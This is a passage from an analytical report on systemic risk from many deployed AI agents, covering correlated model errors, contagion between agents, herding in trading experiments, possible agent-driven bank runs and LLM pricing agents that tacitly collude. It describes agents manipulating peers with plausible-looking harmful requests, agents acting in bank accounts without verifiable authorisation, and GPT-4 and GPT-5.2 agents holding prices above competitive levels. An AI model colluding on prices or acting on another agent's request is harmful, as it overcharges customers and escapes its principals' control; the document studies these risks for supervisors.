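Here N is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. A million would be worth only about 1.69, because the formula can never exceed 1/r. This limit is another form of the floor from the common-shock theorem. Errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of those would be worth about 1.1 independent estimates, only a little less than 30 from different models.

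Switching to another company's model seems to add little independence. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but after allowing for accuracy the difference was only 2 percentage points on the 71-model set and 7 on the larger one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) added a checker from a different model family to make errors more independent, but they weren't.

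Whether models fail together may depend more on how capable they are than on who made them. In Kim and colleagues' data, pairs of accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trading decision that a sensible response to mispricing would explain. Across the 21 pairs, the more capable the two models were, the more closely the remaining parts of their decisions matched, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a leading model and an openly available one had an error correlation of just 0.07, so a mix of strong and weaker models was more varied than a mix of strong ones.

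Some evidence goes against this pattern. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared errors across 62 tasks and found that those of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The weaker models failed alike, with an average correlation of 0.90. Two models are too few to overturn the other results, but they suggest that convergence among strong models depends on the task.

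It is also unclear why the errors coincide. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from the same training data, or the questions may be hard and contain a tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that corrects for tempting answers by checking how often other models choose them. The cause matters for the remedy, because replacing AI agents with people wouldn't help much if the questions would mislead any competent reader. The lower correlation among human forecasters suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation, although it was measured in other studies with different questions.

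### When every model fails

Most of these studies compare models two at a time. A supervisor cares more about how often all of them fail together, which pairwise figures cannot determine. For example, three agents might each fail half the time, with zero correlation between any two. If all three are fully independent, they fail together one time in eight. If the number of failures is always even, they never all fail, and if it is always odd, they all fail one time in four.

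Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly. Sixty-seven models from 21 providers each attempted 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2 per cent. A model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 per cent. The gap grew as Chen added models, which is what a common shock would produce. If a fraction π of problems defeats everyone, and each model otherwise fails independently with probability α, then m models all fail with probability

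π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

The last part shrinks towards zero as m grows, but π remains. With only seventeen problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

Chen gave the models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each of them right, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same ten questions wrong. Lucky guesses presumably hide some joint failures in multiple-choice tests. Agents rarely get a list of options to choose from, so most of the published figures may understate how often they fail together.

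In another respect, the studies may overstate the risk of many agents failing at once, because a test puts the same question to every model, whereas agents in use mostly work on different things at different times. The studies show that models share weaknesses, but not how often something triggers the same weakness in thousands of agents at once.

Ross and colleagues tested one such trigger, false news, in a simulated market for a single asset. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders, which all used the same model in each run. When the commentary was mixed and harmless, the AI traders kept the price closer to the asset's true value than the random traders did. Then every trader received eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven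 times what random traders alone would have produced.

Using several models would have helped only partly, because the traders shared the news as well as the model. Ross and colleagues give a formula that splits each agent's error into one part shared across its model family, one shared across the whole population and one unique to the agent. Mixing model families means that fewer agents share the first part, but it leaves the population-wide part unchanged. In separate runs, the same commentary misled three different models, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

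### Is one good model safer than several worse ones?

Using a variety of models means that some people have to use worse ones. If one model is much better tested than the others, it may be wiser for everyone to use it and accept that its rare failures will coincide.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against judging shared algorithms by analogy with farming, where planting a single crop risks losing the whole harvest. They doubt that sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that some people are rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues' results on hiring are mixed. In their simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Had the firms ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got none, although some of them may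 have been poor candidates. Yet when firms competed to fill jobs, they made the best hires with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models were more accurate than a random mix, though their errors were more alike. The firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model.

Pooling models' answers also often adds little accuracy or reduces it, compared with using the best model alone. Chen took a majority vote among every trio from 15 models, and on hard questions the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member. When the models were about equally good, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best model, but by less than 3 points. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone.

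But these votes test how to get one good answer, whereas in an agent population each deployer acts on its own model's answer. The Colombian results illustrate the regulator's dilemma with measured error rates. If every law firm used the best model, they would all be wrong on the same 9.5 per cent of the questions. If they spread themselves over the 15 models, the average firm would be wrong more often, but all the firms would be wrong together on only 1.6 per cent of the questions. In Chen's maths test, the corresponding figures are 16.4 per cent for the best model and 5.2 per cent for all 67 models.

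Whether it is worth using a variety of models depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. In the example of deployers choosing between models A and B, everyone should use A if total harm is proportional to the number of agents that are down. If harm grows with the square of that number, so that twice as many failures do four times the damage, an even split is better as long as B breaks down on fewer than about 3 days in 100. If B breaks down more often than that, putting a smaller share of agents on it still helps. At 4 days in 100, putting a fifth of the agents on B makes the expected harm about 19 per cent lower than if everyone used A. These calculations assume that the two models fail independently. Real models share some weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

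Another objection is that a shared flaw is one company's failure. The developer made one mistake and a thousand agents inherited it, so ordinary product testing, applied to the developer, would have been enough. This is partly right, because correcting the model is often the quickest way to stop the harm, and a supervisor that looked only at deployers would overlook the developer, who can make that correction.

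It still leaves two problems. First, no testing removes every flaw, so someone has to decide how rare failures must be. A model that breaks down on 1 day in 100 might be acceptable if ten shops use it, but not if every hospital in a country does. A standard that accounts for this depends on who else uses the model, which makes it macroprudential even if only one company has to meet it. Second, some common exposures span several companies. When 67 models from 21 providers all fail on the same problem, correcting one model does not fix the other 66.

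### How a fault spreads

Failure can spread by contagion between agents that use each other's output, share tools or follow each other's requests, even if they have no shared weakness at the start. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, Haldane and May drew on models of food webs and infectious disease to explain how distress spreads between banks. Nagaraj and Lee apply the same mathematics to agents.

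The central quantity is the branching ratio, β, which is the number of other agents to which one faulty agent passes its fault, on average. It equals the average number of links per agent, c, times the probability q that a link transmits the fault:

β = c × q

If each agent has links to eight others, and each link has a 10 per cent chance of transmitting a fault, β is 0.8. The first faulty agent passes the fault to 0.8 others on average, those pass it to 0.64, and so on. The average total is five faulty agents, including the first, whether the population is a thousand or a million. If the chance of transmission rises to 15 per cent, β is 1.2. Each round of new cases is then larger than the last, on average, and the spread slows only when the fault starts to run out of agents it hasn't reached.

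The final size of such an outbreak follows from a short argument. Call the affected share of the population S. An agent escapes only if none of its links brings it the fault from an affected agent. The number of links that would do so averages β × S, and when links are random the chance of having none is exp(−βS). The share that doesn't escape is therefore

S = 1 − exp(−βS)

When β is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, meaning that the outbreak reaches a negligible share of a large population. Above 1 there is a second solution, which is 31 per cent at a β of 1.2, 64 per cent at 1.6 and 80 per cent at 2. In a population of 1,000, raising the chance of transmission from 10 to 15 per cent turns an outbreak of about five agents into one that can reach more than 300. Many faults die out in the first few steps, and at a β of 1.2 a fault that starts in a randomly chosen agent causes a large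 outbreak about 31 per cent of the time.

Because the threshold is sharp, supervisors will find it hard to judge the risk of contagion from past incidents. A population's β can rise from 0.5 to 0.9 while incidents become only slightly larger, and then a modest further increase makes a population-wide failure possible.

Nagaraj and Lee assume that links are spread at random, which understates the risk when a few agents have far more links than the rest. Suppose 90 per cent of agents have four links and 10 per cent have 44, so that the average is still eight. A fault that moves along links tends to reach the well-connected agents because more links lead to them. By the standard formula for such networks, an agent reached in this way has 25 further links on average. With a 10 per cent chance of transmission, β is then 2.5 instead of 0.8, and the population is far above the threshold. Supervisors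 could detect this by checking the few best-connected agents, but not from the average number of links.

### Barriers and variety

One defence is segmentation, which divides the population into groups with no links between them. Nagaraj and Lee show that if β is 2 within each group, a fault that starts in one place can reach 80 per cent of an undivided population, 40 per cent of one split into two groups, 10 per cent with eight groups and 5 per cent with sixteen. The barriers stop the outbreak from spreading to other groups, but they don't make it milder inside the group where it starts.

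That limit applies to each starting point separately, so if a fault appears in every group at once, the total is 80 per cent again, as it was without the barriers. An attacker might cause this deliberately, or an update to a model that all the groups use could cause it by accident.

Variety among models also makes links less likely to transmit faults. Suppose a technical fault can pass only between agents on the same foundation model. If everyone uses that model, each faulty agent might pass the fault to two others on average (β = 2). If only half of the agents use it, half the links from a faulty agent lead to agents that are immune, and β drops to 1, where large outbreaks stop. A shared model therefore makes contagion easier as well as creating common exposure.

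### Counting messages as well as technical links

Agents that can write to each other have a second way to pass on a fault. A faulty agent may send a request that looks legitimate. This persuades the receiving agent to carry it out with its own valid permissions, even though the receiving agent is working properly.

Nagaraj and Lee treat messages as a separate network. If each agent can address c′ others on average, and each of those accepts a harmful request with probability p (not the shock probability from earlier), the combined branching ratio is

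β = c × q + c′ × p

Suppose the technical links contribute 0.8 and the messages 0.4. Each figure is below 1, so a department that checked only its own network would report no danger. Together they add up to 1.2, which is enough for an outbreak that reaches 31 per cent of the population.

Adding the two figures assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the fault by both routes, as an agent with a technical fault does. If a persuaded agent can only pass on the message, a large outbreak requires one of the figures to exceed 1 by itself, so a population with 0.8 and 0.4 would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee expect persuaded agents usually to use both routes, because in a shared workspace the harmful action is often to write something into a document that other agents use. They also recommend adding the figures as a precaution, since the sum can only overstate the risk.

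Messages can also carry an outbreak between segmented systems. Suppose a company divides its technical systems into sixteen groups but lets agents in all of them write to each other. If messages alone contribute 1.2 to the reproduction number, the average number of agents that each affected agent affects early in an outbreak, then an outbreak that takes hold will still reach at least 31 per cent of all the agents. Dividing the technical systems further does not lower that minimum.

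The two networks also need different protections. Isolating tools and changing passwords reduce technical transmission but aren't designed to stop a convincing message. To protect against such messages, Nagaraj and Lee suggest letting agents see whether an instruction comes from their own user or from another agent, giving requests from other agents no authority of their own, and limiting who can write to whom. They suspect that variety among models is less useful against persuasion than against technical exploits. An exploit often works on only one kind of software, while a good pretext is tailored to the task and might fool any model that does it.

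There is still little evidence on how readily real agents pass on errors. In the news-rewriting experiment with GPT-3.5, mistakes built up along a chain of rewrites, but each article went to just one successor, so the experiment could not show whether errors multiply when many agents read the same text. The closest evidence that Nagaraj and Lee report is on copying among traders. Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment in which finance professionals sometimes ignored their own information and followed the crowd. The professionals did this in roughly 20 per cent of their decisions, compared with 0 to 9 per cent for the models. That suggests models don't automatically adopt each other's errors, although they followed the crowd more when told to maximise profit.

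In the same study, however, Hansen and Lee also swapped the colours that labelled good and bad news, so that red meant good and green meant bad, while still stating the probabilities in full. About a quarter of the models' decisions then became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. Nagaraj and Lee take this as a sign that a message's presentation can override its content. If so, the chance that an agent accepts a misleading request may not be small. Nobody has yet measured the branching ratio of a working agent population.

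## How do agents' reactions make a crisis worse?

Contagion needs a fault that can pass from one agent to another, but agents without faults can also make a crisis worse. This happens when each agent takes a sensible precaution against bad news and the precautions add to the bad news. This effect, called procyclicality, worries bank supervisors. Its simplest example is a fund that invests with borrowed money.

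### A fund that has to sell

Suppose a fund owns assets worth 100. It bought them with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its investors' money, which is its equity. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 10, the most its lenders allow.

1. Prices fall by 1 per cent. The assets are now worth 99, the debt is still 90, and equity drops to 9.
2. Leverage is now 11. With equity of 9 the fund may hold only 90 of assets, so it sells 9 and repays 9 of its debt.
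3. The sale pushes prices down a little more. Every fund with the same limit takes another loss and has to sell again.

A loss of 1 has forced a sale of 9. Suppose that after each 1 per cent fall, the selling by all such funds lowers prices by another 0.5 per cent. That second fall causes half as much selling as the first, which lowers prices by 0.25 per cent, and so on:

total fall = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 per cent

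The fund ends up losing about 19 per cent of its equity, compared with 10 per cent from the original fall alone. If each fall in prices caused another nine-tenths as large, prices would fall by 10 per cent in total. If each caused another at least as large, prices would keep falling until someone outside the loop intervened, such as an investor with cash who thought the assets were cheap.

The loop also works when prices rise. A 1 per cent rise lifts equity to 11 and allows the fund to buy 9 more, which pushes prices up further. Lower leverage weakens the loop in both directions. A fund with assets of 100 and equity of 20 has to sell only 4 after a 1 per cent fall. If the effect on prices is proportional to the selling, prices fall by about 1.3 per cent in total instead of 2.

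AI agents can create the same loop without borrowing. Suppose a thousand firms each tell an agent to keep its risk within a limit, and measure risk as the size of the holding times the typical daily price movement. A holding of 100 in an asset that moves 1 per cent a day is exactly at the limit. If the daily movement rises to 1.25 per cent, the agent has to cut its holding to 80. When a thousand agents sell at the same time, their sales make the price move more, the measured risk rises again, and the agents have to make another cut.

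Each of these agents is doing what its owner asked, and the rule is prudent for any firm on its own. The first price movement may come from outside, but the extra fall is an emergent harm by the tests used for the restocking agents. Human risk managers follow similar rules, so the problem isn't new, but agents may make it worse by acting faster and never hesitating.

### The social multiplier

The strength of the loop depends on how much each agent reacts to the others. Nagaraj and Lee add this to their model of common shocks with one extra term:

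harm from agent k = aₖ × J + λ × (average harm from the other agents) + ξₖ

As before, J is the shock that hits everyone, aₖ is the agent's exposure to it, and ξₖ represents the agent's own mishaps. The new quantity λ is the agent's responsiveness, which is at least 0 and less than 1. When λ is 0.5, an agent adds half of the others' average harm to its own.

Averaging over all the agents gives an equation with the average on both sides, since each agent's harm depends on everyone else's. The solution is

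average harm = (J + average mishaps) / (1 − λ)

Economists call 1 / (1 − λ) the social multiplier. It is the same sum as for falling prices, with λ in place of 0.5. In the common-shock illustration, Nagaraj and Lee find that the floor rises from 0.75 per agent to about 1.07 if λ is 0.3 and about 1.88 if λ is 0.6.

Constant responsiveness enlarges a shared shock but doesn't create one. If the shock never happens and λ is 0.6, the agents' own mishaps of 0.15 become 0.375 each. In a large population, this harm is nearly the same every day, because the variation in the agents' separate mishaps averages out before the multiplier acts on it. The worst days are therefore hardly worse than an average day. Anyone who blames a crisis on agents talking to each other also has to identify the shared shock that their talking amplified.

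The limit depends on agents reacting in proportion to what they see. The restocking agents reacted in steps, so their orders could settle at either of two levels, and the formula no longer gives a single answer. If the agents had been slightly more sensitive, an ordinary busy day might have pushed their orders from the lower level to the higher.

### Agents that react more under stress

Nagaraj and Lee's more surprising result is about agents whose responsiveness changes. People under time pressure tend to defer to colleagues, and Nagaraj and Lee suspect that agents may do the same.

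In this example, no two agents share a model, a tool or a data feed, and no common shock does direct damage. Direct harm comes only from the agents' own mishaps, which again average 0.15. On 97 per cent of days, λ is 0.1 and the average harm is 0.15 / 0.9, or 0.167. On the other 3 per cent, which are stressful, λ rises to 0.6 and the average harm is 0.15 / 0.4, or 0.375.

The mean over all days is 0.173. The stressful days all fall within the worst 5 per cent of days and make up three-fifths of that group, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.167, or 0.292. Adding agents does not reduce the expected shortfall. Using more kinds of model doesn't reduce it either, because every agent already has its own kind.

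These agents share a stress that reaches all of them at once. The stress harms nobody directly and only makes the agents pay more attention to one another, but that is enough to produce a risk that diversification cannot remove.

One remedy is to divide the agents into groups that react only to their own members. Nagaraj and Lee find that adding groups reduces the risk slowly. The expected shortfall is 0.119 above the mean with one group, 0.023 above it with 16, and still 0.011 above it with 64. These figures assume that each group has its stressful days at different times, but a market-wide panic would hit every group at once. The other remedy is to design agents that don't become more deferential when conditions are bad.

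Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in copying under stress a conjecture and say that no experiment has tested it. They propose giving agents less time, conflicting information, or instructions that penalize being wrong alone more heavily, and then measuring whether the agents copy each other more. If they don't, the second result doesn't apply in practice and only the simple multiplier remains.

### Predictions that change what they predict

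Meng and Chen derive a multiplier of the same form from performative prediction, in which a forecast helps to bring about what it forecasts. For example, if many AI systems predict that a company will struggle, its share price may fall, and the company then struggles because it is harder to raise money. Developers then retrain the systems on data that includes these effects, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

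The strength of the loop in their model is

r = (share of investors using AI × similarity of AI signals × feedback from prices) / price impact

where price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Losses in extreme events are larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − r). Similar signals alone make prices more volatile, but with no feedback r is zero and nothing multiplies the losses. Nagaraj and Lee's result was the mirror image of this, since constant reactions without a shared shock left the worst days no worse than the rest.

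Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35 for US investment managers, which would make extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. These figures are rough. They come from the quarterly holdings of 10,957 managers between 2013 and 2024, mostly before AI agents existed. Meng and Chen inferred the share of managers using AI, about 70 per cent, from how similar the managers' portfolios became, and they say their estimate of the feedback does not establish causation. They also say AI adoption makes markets less deep, but in their equations it reduces price impact, which normally means a deeper market.

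In this model, unlike the others, people get worse at judging investments as they rely on AI. If the pressure to use AI later eases to the level at which the market stopped using a mix of methods, the mix does not return, because human judgement has become a worse alternative.

### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

None of these models establishes how strongly real agents react to each other. The most direct evidence comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), which repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in 2009. Lee also co-wrote the theory of the social multiplier.

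The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal about its value that is right 70 per cent of the time. In every round, all the traders state what they would do on a good signal and on a bad one, and a computer picks one of them to trade. The others see that trade, and the price adjusts. Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to agents built on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. Each version of the experiment had four sessions of eight rounds.

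In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders do best by following their private signals. The agents did so in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades, so copying other traders can be profitable. There the agents followed their own signals 97 per cent of the time and the professionals 51 per cent.

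The averages combine models that behaved very differently. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98 per cent of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37 per cent, mostly because Claude often declined to trade on one of the two signals.

The herding rates that Nagaraj and Lee quote, up to 9 per cent for agents and roughly 20 per cent for professionals, include trades against the crowd as well as trades with it. In a later draft, Hansen and Lee (2026) estimated that the professionals followed the crowd in only about 5 to 6 per cent of decisions, and the agents never did.

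The agents' written reasoning makes this result less reassuring, because it suggests that they avoided herding largely by ignoring what the other traders had done. In one round, four of the six previous traders had bought and the price had reached 62. The agent valued the asset at 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. Had it taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 96 and 83, and the right choice would have been to join the crowd and buy on either signal.

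### What instructions and labels change

When Hansen and Lee told agents to act as professional traders trained to maximise profits for their firm, the agents behaved much as before.

More specific guidance did change the agents' behaviour. Hansen and Lee reran the second version and told the agents whenever theory showed that herding was the best choice. Herding was best in 82 per cent of decisions, and the agents herded in 47 per cent. On these figures they took more than half of such opportunities, although Nagaraj and Lee describe agents as leaving most of them unused. The agents' average earnings rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's play money. In a real market nobody could give such precise guidance, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right.

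Hansen and Lee then used these results to simulate longer markets of 100 rounds. With the original agents, prices moved quickly towards the asset's true value, faster than with human traders. With the guided agents, the typical market did even better, but the average error never disappeared. By the last round, the error on a scale of 100 was at most 0.13 in three-quarters of the markets, but 99.99 in the worst one. In a few markets, the first trades had followed a wrong signal and the other agents had sensibly copied them. A supervisor would therefore prefer the guided agents when judging by the median market, but not when judging by the worst cases.

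When green meant good news and red meant bad, the agents followed their signals 99 per cent of the time, but this fell to 51 per cent when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, which accounted for all of the plain errors, a quarter of all decisions. Llama 3 followed the crowd more often, while Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro behaved almost as before. The share of plain errors was one quarter only because the experiment gave four models equal weight. If every firm in a market had used Claude 3.5, every decision would have been wrong without any agent copying another. All four models are now old, and Hansen and Lee suggest that the problem may shrink as models improve, since the strongest reasoner of the four was hardly affected.

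### Markets made up of AI traders

Other researchers have let AI agents set prices among themselves, with different results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that agents usually kept prices near the asset's true value and seldom produced the booms and busts that human traders do. Hansen and Lee point out that these agents knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate the true value. The agents' final portfolios were also more alike than people's, which suggests that their strategies varied less.

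Two papers from April 2026 are less comforting. *Machine Spirits* recreated a well-known laboratory market with six agents and 50 periods, and found that behaviour varied widely between models. A market's stability may therefore depend on which models its traders use. *Dissecting AI Trading* found that agents showed many of the habits of human investors, but acted on their expectations far more consistently. People who expect prices to fall often do nothing, which slows a sell-off. Sell-offs would be faster among agents that always act on their expectations.

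The same paper reports that changes to agents' prompts can steady a market, and suggests that regulators could require such "cognitive guardrails". But a different prompt could make agents react more strongly, and the firms that write the prompts care about their own returns. Nagaraj and Lee say that the operator's instructions set how responsive agents are, so responsiveness is not a constant of the technology. Hansen and Lee also cite Muntoni (2025), in which AI traders produced steadier prices than people under some settings and instructions but not others.

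### The flash crash of 2010

Automated traders have already turned a large order into a crash. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account in a joint report that September.

According to the regulators, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, when investors were already nervous. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon began to sell as well.

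With few other buyers, the high-frequency programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The futures fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes and by another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

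This loop resembles the leveraged fund's, except that the selling program reacted to trading volume, while the fund reacts to losses. The program's designers had treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, which is usually true. The high-frequency traders also switched from buying to selling as conditions got worse. Meng and Chen cite research by Brogaard and colleagues (2014), which found that such traders generally do less to keep a market liquid when prices are volatile. This gives some support to the idea that reactions change under stress, though these programs followed fixed rules and were not modern AI agents.

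The crash counts as an emergent harm if a selling program need only carry out its owner's order, because then every program worked as it should. If a sound program must also have a price limit, this one was faulty and its fault set off the rest. People still disagree about the trigger. In 2015, US authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the fall. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", which means placing orders that a trader intends to cancel. Borio's remark that the trigger is the least interesting part of a crisis fits this case well, because a five-second pause ended the plunge before anyone had identified the cause.

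### Could agents start a bank run?

A bank run follows the same logic as the early orders for stock. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot pay everyone at once, so depositors who expect others to withdraw have good reason to withdraw first.

Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs. He said agents might notice a better interest rate or signs of financial strain and move deposits automatically (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). He was concerned that a run could take only minutes, too fast for banks to raise cash in their usual ways or for supervisors to step in (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*, 2026). The economist Simon Johnson told a US congressional hearing that once agents spot a weakness, deposits would leave in "seconds,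 not minutes", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

Others think such a run is possible but unlikely, because agents face technical hurdles in moving people's money and most depositors are slow to do anything about their accounts. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reported these reasons six weeks before Barr's speech.

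A hypothetical bank helps to separate the two arguments. It has deposits of 100 and can pay out 15 immediately. Bad news leads customers to withdraw 5, and each withdrawal of 1 prompts others to withdraw another 0.8. Successive rounds of withdrawals are therefore 5, 4, 3.2 and so on, approaching a total of 25. The bank runs out of cash in the fifth round, so it has four days to borrow or sell assets if each round takes a day, and four minutes if each takes a minute.

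Faster withdrawals give the bank less time to respond, but they don't change the total withdrawn. That total depends on how many depositors react, so inertia reduces it. If agents control only a fifth of the deposits and nobody else reacts, each withdrawal of 1 prompts only another 0.16. The total is about 6, and the bank survives however fast the agents are. Barr's point about speed and the sceptics' point about inertia are therefore compatible.

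How much agents worsen a bank run depends mostly on how much money they come to control, and whose money it is. Deposit insurance gives small savers little reason to run, so a few companies with large uninsured balances could do more damage than millions of households. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023 without AI agents, and most of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

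The evidence on technical hurdles is mixed. Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without authorisation the banks could verify. That suggests some customers want agents to handle their money, but also that banks have good reason to block them. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of the Fed's survey contacts named AI as a salient risk, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the worries it lists are cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow. Barr also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

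His two triggers would also work differently from each other. Agents that move money to a bank with a better interest rate would do so even if no other agent existed, so their withdrawals just add up. Agents that watch for signs of strain may treat those withdrawals as a sign, which starts the loop. A harmless search for better rates could therefore set off a run on a healthy bank.

According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, the safeguards Barr called for include technical limits on what an agent can do and checks that the customer has consented to the specific action. Consent checks would stop an agent that exceeded its authority, but not a run by agents whose customers had told them to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Limits on the size or speed of transfers could slow such a run, but they would also delay customers who need their money quickly.

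## Can well-functioning agents settle into harmful patterns?

Some harms arise without a shock or a fault, when agents that each pursue their goals competently settle into a stable pattern that is bad for them or for other people. Forced selling and bank runs, by contrast, need a trigger, such as a fall in prices or a worrying rumour. Researchers have looked for harmful stable patterns among agents that set prices, share a limited resource or have to agree on a convention.

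### How good choices add up to a bad result

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 1 per unit. Every day, ten customers buy one unit each from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop's agent can charge 4 or 3.

| | Shop B charges 4 | Shop B charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A charges 4 | A earns 15, B earns 15; customers pay 40 | A earns 0, B earns 20; customers pay 30 |
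| Shop A charges 3 | A earns 20, B earns 0; customers pay 30 | A earns 10, B earns 10; customers pay 30 |

If the shops compete for only one day, each earns more by charging 3, whatever the other charges. It earns 20 instead of 15 if the other shop charges 4, and 10 instead of 0 if the other shop charges 3. Both agents therefore charge 3, which benefits customers, and each earns 10 instead of the 15 it would have earned if both had charged 4.

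If the shops compete every day, the best reply can change. Suppose each agent charges 4 until the other undercuts it, and then charges 3 from then on. Undercutting gains 5 today and loses 5 on every later day, so it is profitable only if the agent expects less than one more day of trading. Otherwise both agents keep charging 4, without either making a mistake or sending the other a message, and the customers pay 10 a day more than they would at a price of 3.

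Now suppose the agents run two fishing boats on one lake, with the same earnings as in the shops. A small catch corresponds to charging 4, and a large catch to charging 3. Here competition does the damage, because two large catches leave each owner with 10 instead of 15. Agents that can look ahead and hold back protect the lake, but the same ability leads them to overcharge customers in the shops.

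A steady overcharge is also easy to miss with measures designed for crises. If customers lose 10 every day, their average loss on the worst 5 per cent of days is 10 as well.

The table doesn't show what real agents will do, because charging 3 every day is also a stable pattern. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory of repeated games identifies which outcomes can last but not which one a particular learning process will reach. Finding out which one it reaches requires experiments.

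### Agents that set prices

Economists first studied this with simpler programs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had programs set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each choice earns in the long run. Prices ended up above the competitive level, at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then slowly raised their prices back up. Critics replied that such programs need long and costly training, and that some of the apparent collusion came from programs that hadn't experimented enough to discover that undercutting pays.

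Language models can set prices without special training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not mention co-operating or retaliating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

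Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, which often led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, but the average price was still 1.69. The average stayed at 1.69 when the agents were told that early profits were better than later ones, which should make undercutting more attractive.

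To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early round, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price, while notes about undercutting led it to set a lower one. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, which may not reflect what drives their choices. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them can hardly be the whole explanation.

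In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and again found prices above the competitive level. They used the prompt that had produced the higher prices before. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits rose less, to about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

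*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism about competition. Two agents built on a version of DeepSeek-R1 and told to value future profits set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its rival. With three sellers, the markup was 36 per cent, but it was only 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

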